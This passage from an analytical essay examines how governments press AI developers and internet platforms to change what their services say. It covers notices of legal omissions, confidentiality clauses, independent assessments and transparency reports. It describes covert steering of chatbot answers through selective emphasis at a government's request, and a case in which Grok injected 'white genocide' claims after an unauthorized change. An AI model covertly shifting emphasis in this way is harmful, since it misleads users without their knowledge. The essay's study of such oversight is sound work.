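Even a specific notice leaves out the history of the restriction. If the ministry had also asked OpenAI to remove the press groups' criticism and OpenAI had refused, the user wouldn't learn about it. The user also wouldn't know whether a court had ordered the omission or OpenAI's lawyers had read the law cautiously. The difference matters to anyone who wants to challenge the restriction, because a court order can be appealed, while a lawyer's caution would have to be raised with OpenAI.

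OpenAI promises to identify the added information but does not clearly promise to explain where it came from. Readers would probably treat the claim about foreign agents very differently if the label named the ministry. Labeling the claim only as "added" could make it look like a helpful correction.

The change in emphasis is the hardest for this approach to handle. The changed answer contains the same facts as the ordinary one, so there is no particular sentence to flag. OpenAI forbids the change in the Spec, where it lists selective emphasis as a form of steering and tells the model to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. But the user has to trust that OpenAI followed the rule. If the ministry's letter asking for more attention to the law's benefits were published, readers would at least know what to look for. A government that wants to influence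 opinion without attracting notice has good reason to ask for a change in emphasis, so this seems like the most serious weakness of relying on notices.

Informal pressure raises a similar problem. OpenAI promises to notify users when it omits content because of legal requirements, but a phone call from a minister isn't a legal requirement. The company could reply that under its own rules, such a call shouldn't change consumer ChatGPT at all, so there would be nothing to report. That is stricter in principle than the Board's proposal, which would require the company to disclose the change. But companies sometimes give in without telling users why, as Google appears to have done over Gemini's answers about Modi. If OpenAI gave in, its promise about legal omissions wouldn't clearly require it to explain the change to users.

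A notice also needs something to trigger it. A filter can attach a standard message whenever it blocks an answer. But if fine-tuning has taught the model to avoid a subject, there may be no separate program to detect the omission, and OpenAI would then have to train the model to write the notice itself. Since models are unreliable at explaining their own behavior, some notices would probably be missing or wrong.

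### Notices in search results and on web pages

The idea of notifying users is older than chatbots. When Google launched a censored search engine in China in January 2006, it told users on affected results pages that some results were missing because of local laws, regulations and policies. The notice didn't identify the missing pages or the officials who wanted them removed.

Google often had no specific request to publish. Clive Thompson reported in the New York Times Magazine that year that the company had set up a computer in China to test which foreign websites the government blocked, then added those sites to its own blacklist. A report listing every official demand would have missed this kind of censorship, but the message on the results page covered it. Users still could not tell whether Google had guessed correctly what the government wanted. Google stopped censoring its Chinese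 results in 2010, when it began sending users in mainland China to its Hong Kong site.

The web later got a general version of the same message. Web servers answer each page request with a numeric status code, such as 404 for a page they cannot find. In 2016, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, published a standard for code 451, which a server sends when it withholds a page for legal reasons. The standard recommends that the reply explain the legal demand, including who made it and which law applies. This goes further than OpenAI's commitment, which would give the user a reason but not necessarily the name of the authority.

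Code 451 has limits too. A server can use a different code or make the page appear not to exist, and according to the standard, some authorities may want to keep their demands secret. The code suits web pages because each has an address and is either available or not, but a paragraph that ChatGPT writes for one user has no earlier version for a server to withhold.

The closest equivalent in ChatGPT is its web search. *Transparency & content moderation*, which OpenAI last updated in May 2026, says that OpenAI may block certain search results and may not link to websites with illegal content. The page doesn't mention telling users that a result is missing, although OpenAI had made its promise about legal omissions three months earlier. Search would be a natural place to start notifying users, because a blocked link is a discrete item and Google showed how to flag one two decades ago.

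### What other developers publish

Anthropic also publishes a constitution, a document about how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes it as a way to make the values that shape a model more transparent. According to thezvi, the constitution emphasizes character and virtue more, while OpenAI relies more on rules of action. Outsiders can probably check whether a model follows a rule about giving both sides of a dispute more easily than whether it lives up to a general commitment to good character.

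The version of Claude's constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 contains one fairly concrete protection. By default, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, and businesses that build on Claude cannot switch this off. This is less informative than OpenAI's promised notice because users may get no reason, but it also applies to products that other organizations run, where OpenAI only encourages transparency. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and says that some specialized models don't fully fit it, so a version of Claude built for a government might not have this protection.

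xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, has published some of its system instructions. It began doing so in May 2025, after an unauthorized change led Grok to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Publishing the instructions lets readers see the exact wording of a change at that layer, including a change in emphasis that an in-response notice would miss. It wouldn't reveal a change that a developer made through fine-tuning or a filter.

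### Whether the notices have appeared

OpenAI's promise is specific enough that people should eventually be able to check whether it has kept it, but the company's public record offers little evidence so far. The entries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* from February to August 2026 cover new and retired models, changes in tone and a revision of the Model Spec, but none announces notices about local law. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the same kind of entries up to 24 November, doesn't list such an announcement either.

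OpenAI does use the notes to tell customers about some differences between countries. In one November entry, it says that organizations whose models run on computers in the UAE will keep access to an older model for now. But it doesn't say in the notes whether any model answers differently there.

This is only weak evidence that the notices don't exist. OpenAI may not yet have omitted anything from ChatGPT for legal reasons, or it may have introduced the notices without mentioning them in notes about models. The message about gay rights in Albergotti's article was a hypothetical example, and OpenAI's February post describes what a notice should contain without showing one. OpenAI could easily publish a sample notice and a list of the countries where users might see it, and doing so wouldn't expose any government's correspondence.

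## The case for confidentiality, and for showing the terms only to an overseer

Governments and developers have some good reasons to keep their correspondence private. The best evidence about those reasons comes from the US military, because a lawsuit has made public part of its correspondence with AI companies.

In July 2025, the Department of Defense signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for prototypes of military AI tools. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted. The news site obtained them by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from US federal agencies. One passage, reported in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026),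 defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates".

OpenAI says the passage comes from an early draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers were marked as drafts. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, took that back hours later, and eventually said it was not the final text. In the version of 27 February 2026, the government blacked out everything under the same heading, so outsiders can't check OpenAI's account.

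### What secrecy protects

Private talks let officials ask for too much and let a developer persuade them to accept less. If OpenAI's account is right, that happened here, and a phrase that nobody had agreed to became a headline seven months later. But a line in a yearly report, stating that the military had asked for fewer refusals and OpenAI had declined, would have embarrassed both sides less than the confusion that followed.

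Publicity can also improve an agreement. OpenAI published some of the language from its February deal for the military's classified networks, although The Intercept (2026) objected that these were snippets and that only the contract itself would prove anything. Critics argued that the deal still left room for mass surveillance of Americans. Within days, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the two sides had agreed to adjust it, though they had not yet formally signed the new language. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes the revised clause, which also bars deliberate tracking of Americans through personal data bought from commercial sources. The parallel with changes to model behavior is imperfect, because the clause limits what the military may do with the model rather than what the model answers. Still, the two sides were evidently able to negotiate under public scrutiny. The need for frank negotiation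 seems like a good reason to keep drafts private, but not to withhold the final terms.

Commercial secrecy similarly justifies withholding only some information. A developer can reasonably withhold prices, security arrangements and fine-tuning methods because they are valuable to competitors, but an instruction to avoid discussing the royal succession has little commercial value. Such instructions are easy to separate from commercial details in principle, but the parties may not bother. In the Pentagon papers, the government removed whole descriptions of what it was buying, citing both military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

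Disclosure can also cause diplomatic trouble, especially if a request concerns a third country. Suppose a government asks a developer to use its own name for a disputed island. If the developer publishes the request, the other claimant will probably protest and may demand the opposite. Google Maps has already faced a similar dispute. In early 2025, Google announced that the service would show "Gulf of America" to users in the United States, "Gulf of Mexico" to those in Mexico and both names elsewhere. Mexico protested and later sued. The protest and lawsuit were a real drawback, but people in all three groups could find out why their map said what it did.

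The danger to local staff is a stronger reason for confidentiality. In September 2021, Google and Apple removed a voting app made by allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny from their Russian app stores. The New York Times reported that the Russian authorities had threatened to prosecute specific Google employees in the country. In a case like this, a company could tell an overseer abroad immediately and wait to inform the public until the employees are safe.

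The risk that people will evade a filter justifies withholding its exact terms only if evasion would do harm. It does not justify withholding the terms of a filter on questions about a royal family, because someone who evades that filter only learns something about the family.

### If the customer goes elsewhere

Developers may worry most about losing the contract, as can happen, judging by Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models on classified networks without contractual bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and banned it from government use. A federal judge overturned that decision in August. Google, OpenAI and xAI quickly reached their own agreements. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*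 (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its deal just after Anthropic's talks had collapsed. Anthropic had offered to help the department move to another provider.

But Anthropic lost the work over the restrictions it wanted, not over a plan to publish them. Disclosure is a smaller demand, and a government that badly wants a particular model might accept it. It is also unclear how much the public lost from the switch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said its deal also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. The Intercept concludes that the deal permits any use the government considers legal, and readers can't settle this disagreement without seeing the contract.

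A government can also avoid suppliers altogether by fine-tuning an open model, meaning one whose weights the developer has published. The developer then receives no request to report. The UAE could do this with Falcon, a family of open models from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. G42 went to OpenAI instead, which suggests that it wanted something Falcon didn't offer, perhaps better answers or a famous name. This gives OpenAI some leverage to insist on disclosure, though it will have less as open models improve.

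The lost-contract argument also assumes that the first developer's version would be better for the public than the replacement. OpenAI promotes its country partnerships on this basis, as an alternative to "authoritarian versions of AI". That may well be true of most of the partnerships, but if the terms are secret, the public has to take the word of a developer that is paid for the work.

### How a confidentiality clause works

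No confidentiality clause from an agreement to adapt a model for a whole country appears to be public, but standard procurement terms give a fair idea of what one might contain. A 2024 copy of OpenAI's terms for US federal buyers, from the reseller Carahsoft, begins its definition of confidential information with "any business, technical or financial information". Commercial contracts generally define confidential information as anything the sender marks as confidential or a sensible recipient would recognize as such. They usually exclude information that is already public, that the recipient already had or worked out independently, or that someone else lawfully supplied.

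If a ministry emails a developer a list of subjects that its model should avoid, a clause like this lets the developer use the list to build the model but not show it to outsiders. The developer's reply is its own information, but quoting it would probably reveal the list. If the public can use the finished model, anyone can see that it avoids those subjects, so the developer could arguably describe that behavior without breaching the clause. The behavior is probably confidential too if only officials can use the model.

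The duty of confidentiality commonly continues for a few years after the contract ends, and it covers trade secrets for as long as they stay secret. Some contracts set no end date. Government rules apply to classified material regardless of the contract.

Most confidentiality clauses make an exception for disclosure that the law compels, such as by court order. The company usually has to warn the other party first, so that party can object, and may release only what the law requires. The exception doesn't cover a voluntary promise to the public. A developer that promises to report government requests and then signs an ordinary clause has made two promises and can't keep both, and the government is much better placed than the public to enforce the one made to it.

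### When somebody requests the contract

A freedom-of-information request goes to the public body, not to the developer. In the United States, the agency normally notifies the developer if the request covers its commercial information, and the developer can object. The agency then removes what the statute exempts and releases the rest. A requester who disagrees can sue.

One exemption covers properly classified information about defense or foreign policy. Another covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the agency obtained from outside the government. The Supreme Court held in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has assured the owner of privacy. A confidentiality clause can provide that assurance, so it strengthens the company's objection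 to disclosure, though it can't override the statute.

The clause should be much less useful for withholding the government's own requests. If an official wrote the words "minimal refusal rates", the agency did not obtain them from OpenAI and would struggle to call them OpenAI's trade secret. To withhold them, it would probably have to classify them or find another ground.

British law is somewhat more favorable to people requesting information. A public body can't use the exemption for commercial interests if the public interest in releasing the information is at least as strong as the public interest in withholding it. The exemption for information received in confidence doesn't generally cover terms that a public body has negotiated itself. But freedom of information laws bind only the states that pass them, and often exempt security services. They usually wouldn't apply to a company such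 as G42.

### Agreements that anyone can read

Governments have published several broader agreements with developers. These contain no secrecy clause and very little that anyone would want to hide. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides plan to explore how AI could help people find government information and services online, and hope for AI development that "aligns with our societal values". The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) covers data centers, the use of models in government and the exchange of technical information. It also mentions possible work on safeguards that "uphold democratic values".

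The clearest reference to model behavior is in a memorandum with Anthropic that the Australian Government (2026) published in April. The memorandum lists "ensuring Anthropic models reflect democratic values" among the ways to help the public service adopt AI. Few Australians would object to that, but it could mean very different things in practice. Anthropic might test how Claude explains voting rules, change how Claude discusses a protest against the government, or do nothing because both sides think Claude already complies.

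None of the three memoranda is legally binding. The British ones leave any binding agreements unaffected, and the Australian one allows the parties to make "separate arrangements" for particular projects. Any precise request about a model's answers would probably be in one of those agreements or arrangements. So the memoranda show that a state can announce a partnership, but they are poor evidence that it would publish its requests.

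Officials can publish more exact commitments when they want to. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, signed by both sides, records their agreement on the company's restructuring. It doesn't concern model behavior, but a government could publish a signed list of requested changes in the same way.

### A clause that leaves room for a report

A developer and a government could agree in advance on what the developer may publish. The clause might read:

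> The Developer may publish a yearly report on the Government's requests to change what the model answers, refuses, omits, adds or emphasizes, including oral requests and requests from a company acting for the Government. For each request, the report may include the subject, any legal basis, the Developer's reply and the products affected. It will leave out prices, personal data and wording that would help someone evade a safety filter. The Developer will send the Government a draft 30 days before publication. The Government may delay an entry for one year at a time, but only if publication would endanger a person or an open criminal investigation. The report will include the number of entries the Government has delayed. The Developer may show any request in full to its independent assessor at any time.

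This would let the government correct mistakes and protect people without giving it a veto over embarrassing entries. Readers would see how many entries were delayed, so they could easily spot a state that delayed everything. Including companies that act for a government matters because, in a case like the UAE's, the developer might never receive a letter from a ministry.

The word "may" is a weakness, since the developer could publish nothing. Changing it to "will" would help only a little, because the government could enforce the duty but might prefer that the developer neglect it. The developer would also have to make a matching promise to the public. Even then, no contract can override a statute that makes disclosure a crime.

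### How a confidential assessment works

If a developer can't publish the terms, it can still show them to an independent reviewer. The Global Network Initiative has assessed companies this way for more than a decade. Its assessments have mostly concerned demands to remove content or hand over user data, but the same procedure would also work for requests to change AI models.

The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024) sets out the process. Every two or three years, each member company picks an assessor from the initiative's accredited list. The company and the assessor agree on the fee and may add further confidentiality duties. The assessor reviews the company's procedures and typically eight cases, about half of them on specific government demands. A case on a demand should cover which agency made it, whether the government followed its own laws and how the company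 responded. The cases should also include demands that the company rejected or challenged in court.

| Who | What they can see | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor | Internal documents, and interviews with the people who handled each case | Material the company withholds because of legal duties, legal advice, user privacy, contracts or competition |
| The initiative's Accountability Committee and Board | The assessor's report | Any non-public information that the company has not expressly allowed the assessor to include |
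| The public | Whether the Board thinks the company is making a good-faith effort, with general lessons and examples of requests | Most names, and any non-public information the company wants left out |

The Global Network Initiative's *Assessment FAQ* calls confidentiality "central" to the quality of the process, because it makes companies willing to discuss difficult cases with a Board that includes outsiders who can criticize them. If the Board finds that a company isn't making a good-faith effort, it can require corrective steps, put the company under special review or end its membership.

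The procedure has some useful checks on companies that prefer easy cases. Members that aren't companies can propose cases, and if the assessor and the company don't take one up, the report must explain why. But these members can propose only cases they have heard about, so they could have proposed Gemini's answers about Modi but not a private email from a ministry.

Assessors must also state whether they had enough access, and describe any withholding that materially affected their work. This is more than most transparency reports offer. However, the Global Network Initiative accepts a company's "contractual commitments" as a reason to withhold information. A developer could sign a confidentiality clause with a ministry and then withhold the ministry's requests even from its assessor. To prevent this, the draft clause above permits disclosure to an assessor.

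### What critics say of the assessments

The first assessments to review actual cases covered Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. The Global Network Initiative's *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) acknowledged that claims of attorney-client privilege, which protects legal advice, had limited what assessors could see. All three companies still passed. In *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments*, the digital rights group Access Now considered the report a step forward. The Electronic Frontier Foundation thought the initiative's goal was laudable but found the report's conclusions vague.

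By then, EFF had already left the initiative it had helped to found, withdrawing in 2013 after leaks about surveillance by the US National Security Agency showed how much companies could be unable to tell their partners. In its resignation letter, EFF argued that even fully independent audits would not uncover what a government does secretly in the name of national security. Help Net Security's *EFF leaves the Global Network Initiative* quotes the same letter on how frank companies were expected to be in the initiative's confidential discussions. Legal limits on that frankness are a serious problem for the idea of a confidential overseer, because the law may stop a company from mentioning the most important request.

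The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which had been part of the process, made a different complaint in *Why We're Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016). It said the initiative's Board had retreated from checking whether companies complied with its standards, and called for more transparent and credible assessments. The present test sounds forgiving. A company passes if it makes "a good faith effort to implement the GNI Principles with improvement over time", and it could do that while handling one country's demands badly. The Global Network Initiative says it can't determine whether a company acted appropriately on each of the thousands of requests it receives.

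Requests about model behavior are probably much rarer than takedown requests, so an assessor might be able to read all of them instead of eight cases. But most leading AI developers are outside the system. The initiative's list for the 2024/2025 assessments included Google, Meta and Microsoft, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

### Who should hold the file

Governments already have specialist bodies that work with developers. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced agreements under which the institute would research, test and evaluate Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic (2026) has promised to share findings with Australia's AI Safety Institute. Staff at such institutes could check whether a model behaves as a contract describes, which an ordinary auditor might find difficult. But they work for the executive, so they would not be independent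 when reviewing their own government's requests.

A parliamentary committee is more independent of the ministries that make requests. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee reads classified material and publishes reports with asterisks in place of the text it removes, so readers can at least see where something is missing. A similar committee could review the British government's requests for changes to a model, but it would have no authority to obtain requests made by another government, such as Abu Dhabi's.

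A regulator in the developer's home country could demand the file for every foreign government at once. For most of the companies discussed here, that regulator would be a US agency. OpenAI already consults US officials, including those who oversee export controls, about the security of its country partnerships. It doesn't say whether those officials see terms about model behavior. If they did, the United States would know what its allies wanted their chatbots to avoid saying, and could use this in negotiations unrelated to free expression. The US government also makes requests of its own, as the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI show.

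An independent assessor can work across borders and has less of a stake in any one government's requests. It can see only what the developer agrees to show it, so the contract has to allow access and the developer has to promise not to withhold requests for commercial reasons. The assessor should also publish at least how many requests it saw, which countries made them and how many the developer refused. Otherwise the public couldn't tell a careful assessor from an inactive one. An assessor could do some of what a public report does, but it couldn't replace the in-response notice, because someone asking the model a question still wouldn't know whether a government request had affected the answer.

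## What transparency reports at internet companies have achieved

In 2010, Google became the first company to publish regular counts of the requests it received from governments, including requests to remove content. Twitter followed in 2012 and Facebook in 2013. Takedown requests are the closest precedent for government requests to change a model, and companies have reported them for long enough to give a fair idea of the effects of publishing them.

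Surveillance probably did more than censorship to spread transparency reporting. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents that named companies helping the government collect data. New America's *A Spotlight on Transparency* describes how companies then pushed for the right to report requests from intelligence agencies, which Congress granted in 2015. After that, almost all major online services began reporting requests for user data. TSPA's *History of Transparency Reports*, from an association of people who work in content moderation, counts about 70 internet and telecommunications companies that have voluntarily published regular reports since 2010. Some reports now also cover how companies enforce their own policies. The online marketplace Etsy published the first report of this kind in 2015.

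Transparency reports mostly give totals, but Lumen, a public database at Harvard University, holds copies of the requests themselves. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Twitter is complying with more government demands under Elon Musk* (2023), the center that maintains Lumen has collected requests for more than 20 years from contributors including Google, YouTube, Wikipedia and Reddit. Twitter was already sending notices to the database, then called Chilling Effects, when Kokalitcheva (2015) covered the company's transparency report for Fortune.

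Published copies of requests can reveal problems that don't appear in totals. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, searched Lumen for court orders that people had sent to Google and found dozens of forgeries, which a yearly total would have counted as real orders.

### What one entry contains

In Google's data, a request is whatever a government submits, and an item is a particular link, video or account that the request names. Maynard was a main author of the Greater China portion of Google's transparency report for a decade, and his *Government Requests to Remove Content from Google* explains the format that Google adopted in 2019. For each item, Google gives the country, the type of requester, the product, the stated reason and one of six outcomes: Google removed the item on legal grounds, removed it under its own policies, found it already gone, couldn't find it, didn't have enough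 information, or took no action.

Google also describes a few requests in prose. In one example, Australia's online safety regulator sent three notices under the Online Safety Act 2021 about nine links to violent material, and Google removed all nine from its search results in Australia. The description is three sentences long and includes who made the request, under which law, what it covered, and how Google responded. A comparable entry for a chatbot would answer most of the questions people have about the UAE's version of ChatGPT.

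The share of requests that a company complied with depends on how the company counts. Another of Google's examples concerns court orders to remove 115 links from its search results in France. Google removed 78 and found that the other 37 were already gone. Its compliance rate was 68% or 100%, depending on whether those 37 are counted as removed. Maynard's removal rate includes items that were already gone, so it would be 100%.

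Google has also separated court orders from other requests. The Verge reported that in the second half of 2011, Google complied with 65% of court orders and 47% of what it called "more informal requests", such as those from the police. Companies can evidently count requests made without a court order, at least if they are in writing.

Most entries concern removals, but a few reports include requests to change or add content. The Wikimedia Foundation (2026), which runs Wikipedia, received 953 requests to "alter or remove" content in the first half of 2026. Its summary doesn't separate the two, and the requests came from companies and individuals as well as governments. X's *Removal Requests* (2022), the last full report from before Twitter's sale, includes an order from Singapore over a post that misquoted an official. Twitter showed the government's correction to every user who had engaged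 with the post. A request that a chatbot include a ministry's view in its answers would be fairly similar.

### Google, Meta and X count different things

The three companies' totals are nearly impossible to compare.

| Company | What it counts | Who made the requests | Requests that cite only the company's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Requests, and the items they name | Governments and courts | Included |
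| Meta | Pieces of content it restricted, once for each country | Governments, courts, other organizations and the public | Left out |
| Twitter, in its 2022 report | Legal demands, and the accounts they name | Governments, courts and lawyers for individuals | Left out |

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives by far the largest number. Meta restricted content under local law over 27 million times in the second half of 2025, down from over 35 million in the first half. A few countries require Meta to block certain content automatically, without a separate request for each item, and Meta attributes the drop to slightly fewer automatic blocks in Indonesia. The total is therefore almost no guide to how often officials made requests, or whether they made fewer than before.

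X's *Global Transparency Report H2 2024* lists 97,006 removal requests, of which the company acted on 82%. Japan sent 71% of the requests. X doesn't give the reasons in that report, but in the 2022 report, 96% of Japan's requests cited laws on financial crime, drugs and prostitution, so most of X's total may have little to do with politics. The more worrying requests are a small part of the total, and readers can't identify them from that number alone. In the half-year covered by the 2022 report, Twitter received 47,572 legal demands, of which 326 concerned verified journalists and news outlets. Those 326 named 349 accounts, about twice as many as in the previous report, and Twitter withheld 17 posts.

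Readers can easily confuse the number of removal requests Google receives worldwide with the number of items those requests name. Voronoi (2026), a chart site, reports that governments asked Google to remove approximately 25,000 items in the first half of 2025, and compares this with roughly 1,000 "requests" in early 2011. According to ITPro's *Google*, Google received 3,846 requests naming 24,737 items in the first half of 2013. If 25,000 is a number of items, demand has hardly changed in 12 years. If it is a number of requests, demand has grown more than sixfold. Growth seems more likely, because Google's *Our Content Removal Transparency Report for January to June 2021* describes a long rise in both measures, but the chart isn't enough to confirm it.

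Even one company's figures may not match. Google warns in its *EU DSA Report*, which European law requires, that its voluntary reports use different methods and are not necessarily comparable with it.

### Evidence that reports change behavior

Christopher Parsons, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, has studied the effects of these reports most directly. He examined whether telecommunications companies' voluntary reports about government demands for customer data had changed the conduct of companies or governments (Citizen Lab, *Chris Parsons on the (in)effectiveness of voluntarily produced transparency reports*, 2017). He used a model from *Full Disclosure*, a 2007 book by Fung, Graham and Weil, in which publication works if people use the information in their decisions and the organizations concerned notice and respond.

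Parsons (2017), in *The (In)effectiveness of Voluntarily Produced Transparency Reports*, concludes that the reports were "somewhat effective" because they had changed corporate behavior. But he also found that companies won't necessarily make their reports comparable when politics is calm, and that even comparable reports "may conceal as much as they reveal". An earlier draft found that Canadian companies mostly counted requests and tended to leave out the context that would show how much the requests mattered (Citizen Lab, *Christopher Parsons on the effectiveness of telecommunications transparency reports*, 2015).

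This evidence is useful but limited. Parsons assessed the reports against a model, which can't show how the same companies would have behaved if they had published nothing. Many of them started reporting soon after Snowden's leaks, when customers and politicians were pressing them anyway. He also studied customer data rather than speech. *Mixed traditions* (Ballard and Parsons, 2022) later drew on existing research to describe what makes a report effective, including that outsiders can verify it and that its scope evolves over time. Those criteria are a good standard for designing reports, but they don't measure what reports have achieved.

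The evidence of an effect on governments is weaker still. Requests to Google and Twitter rose to record levels while both companies were publishing them, so publication didn't deter governments in general. But people also used the services much more, and there might have been even more requests without the reports. Nobody seems to have tested whether officials send fewer or narrower requests once they expect the public to see them. This gap is serious because much of the case for publishing every request depends on that effect. A researcher could look for it by comparing similar agencies before and after a company starts to name them.

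### Twitter before and after its sale

Elon Musk bought Twitter (later renamed X) on 27 October 2022, promising more free speech. Six months later, the news site Rest of World analyzed the government requests that Twitter had reported to Lumen. Twitter reported 971 requests in those six months, according to Gruber (2023), who quotes the analysis. The share of such requests with which Twitter fully complied rose from about half before the sale to over 80% afterwards, according to Gizmodo.

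According to The Wire, Turkey made 491 of the requests, Germany 255 and India 50. Twitter complied fully with 44 of India's requests and partly with five. It did not report refusing any country's requests, compared with three refusals in the six months before the sale and five in the six months before that.

The analysis has important weaknesses. It relies on Twitter's own reports, and it combines orders to remove posts with demands to identify anonymous users. Twitter may also have sent Lumen an unrepresentative sample. In a footnote to its 2022 report, the company said it published copies of removal requests that had "resulted in content being withheld". A refused request was therefore less likely to reach Lumen, which may be why there were so few refusals even before the sale. The higher compliance rate could partly reflect a change in what Twitter sent to Lumen.

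Still, the company's own totals also suggest that compliance rose. Twitter acted on 51% of the legal demands covered by its 2022 report. The comparable figure was nearly 71% for the first half of 2024, according to The Washington Times (2024), and 82% for the second half, according to X. Japan's growing share of requests explains some of the increase, since X grants most Japanese requests. But X's compliance with Turkish requests also rose, from 68% in the first half of 2024 to 86% in the second. X probably did become more compliant, though the size of the change is uncertain. Some published figures are also unreliable. IANS's *X will make govt content takedown requests more transparent* (2026) repeats a range of 83% to 98.8% for the period of Musk's ownership, which doesn't match X's own reports for 2024.

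This is probably the best example of what transparency reporting has achieved, because journalists could use the company's records to check a new owner's public promise. However, they had those records largely by luck. Al Jazeera's *Twitter fulfilling more government censorship requests under Musk* reports that Twitter had published no report on government removal requests since July 2022, so the figures came only from its automatic submissions to Lumen. Those submissions then stopped too, on 15 April 2023 according to Techdirt, and Lumen said Twitter had put its data sharing policies "under review". The last 11 days of the six months Rest of World covered therefore probably contain no notices.

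X did not publish another global report until September 2024, and that report contained much less information than earlier ones. The gap came just after the company's sale, when the public had the most reason to want the information. An AI developer could just as easily abandon a voluntary report if it got a new owner or if a large government contract made the report inconvenient.

### How journalists, researchers and users rely on the reports

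Publishing even a simple count of requests can lead a government to explain itself. The Daily Star's *Bangladesh made 279 requests for content removal in first half of 2025* (2025) reported Google's figures for the country's interim government, whose requests covered 1,023 items. Views Bangladesh's *Interim govt made 279 requests to Google in six months* (2025) compared these figures with the first half of 2024, when the previous government made 337 requests covering 4,470 items. It also reported that most of the 2025 requests targeted criticism of the government.

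The government replied that it hadn't asked Google to remove news or commentary unless misinformation or propaganda was involved, and that Google's categories don't include propaganda. Readers couldn't check this because Google had published each request's category but not its text. An AI developer that reported only "political content: 12 requests" would leave readers with the same problem. Publishing the text of even a few requests would have helped much more than using finer categories.

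Researchers can also catch a company contradicting itself. İFÖD, a Turkish free-expression group, compared the reports that platforms file under Turkish law with their global ones. According to Bianet's *Social media platforms turn to censorship to protect commercial interests*, LinkedIn told Turkey that it had received no requests, while its global data for the same period showed that it had complied with 100% of Turkey's requests. When İFÖD asked the Turkish regulator for the platforms' full reports, the regulator confirmed that it had them but refused to release them, calling them trade secrets. The full reports were therefore available to the state that makes the requests but not to the public.

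The totals in transparency reports are less useful in court, because a judge normally has to decide whether one particular order was lawful. A user whose post was removed needs a copy of that order. In October 2026, 21 organizations complained that X and Meta had sent affected users in Turkey only a generic notice, without the blocking orders, according to ABC Color's *Organizaciones de derechos humanos denuncian intensa censura de Internet en Turquía* (2026). The groups asked the platforms to send users the detailed orders so that they could appeal. X's stated policy is to give users a copy of the request unless the law forbids it, so either Turkish law prevented X from sharing the orders or X didn't follow its own policy.

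In September 2026, X began telling individual users when it had limited their posts under local law (Washenko, 2026, *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility*). Users download a file that lists the withheld posts and the country that made the request (Digital Trends, *Think X buried your post?*). Only users who have had an account for a year and posted at least ten times in the previous month can use the tool (Clubic, *X avertira désormais quand des gouvernements imposent la limitation de publications*).

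The file also covers posts that stayed online but ranked lower because of a government-required filter. Clubic found one such filter in X's published ranking code. The filter keeps posts from accounts reported to Brazil's electoral court out of the "For you" feed of people who don't follow them. This matters for AI because lowering a post's rank is a change in emphasis, the kind of change that OpenAI's promised notices would not cover. X can report it because the filter is a separate, named piece of code. However, the tool informs only the post's author, not the people whose feeds omit the post.

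So far, there is no sign that the tool has restrained anyone. İFÖD documented the blocking of 1,270 X accounts in Turkey in September 2026, more than in all of 2025. By December, Bianet's *Turkey blocked more X accounts in the past three months* (2026) reported nearly 5,000 blocking orders since September. This is hardly a fair test, because the tool had only just appeared. But Turkey has also blocked the account that İFÖD used to document its censorship, so the government probably isn't very sensitive to embarrassment.

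### Requests that never reach the count

An official can keep a request out of most of these reports by citing the platform's rules instead of the law. Twitter left out content that officials reported "solely" under its terms of service. Meta leaves out all content it removed under its own policies. Google includes government requests to review content under its policies, which shows that companies can count them.

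In 2022, London's Metropolitan Police asked Meta to review posts containing a drill rap track, and Meta removed a video of it under its own rules. The Oversight Board later used Britain's freedom-of-information law to learn that the police had sent platforms hundreds of requests about music within a year, most of them successful. The public found out through the Board's request rather than from any company's transparency report.

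A company may respond to a formal legal demand by enforcing its own policies. The UAE's telecommunications regulator sent Twitter 12 batches of reports naming 2,851 accounts, citing crimes related to illegal sexual services. Twitter acted on 2,335 of them, mostly under its own policies on spam and illegal goods. Twitter included these requests in its 2022 report because they arrived as legal demands, and it had earlier begun to count legal requests that it resolved under its own terms. If the regulator had used the ordinary form for reporting spam, Twitter could have removed the same accounts without counting a government request.

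In Turkey, İFÖD found that platforms don't clearly separate content that courts ordered them to remove from content that broke their own guidelines. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Tech giants help Ankara censor online speech on a massive scale* reports that TikTok complied with 92.65% of Turkish requests in one period, and İFÖD says the company increasingly cites its guidelines as the reason.

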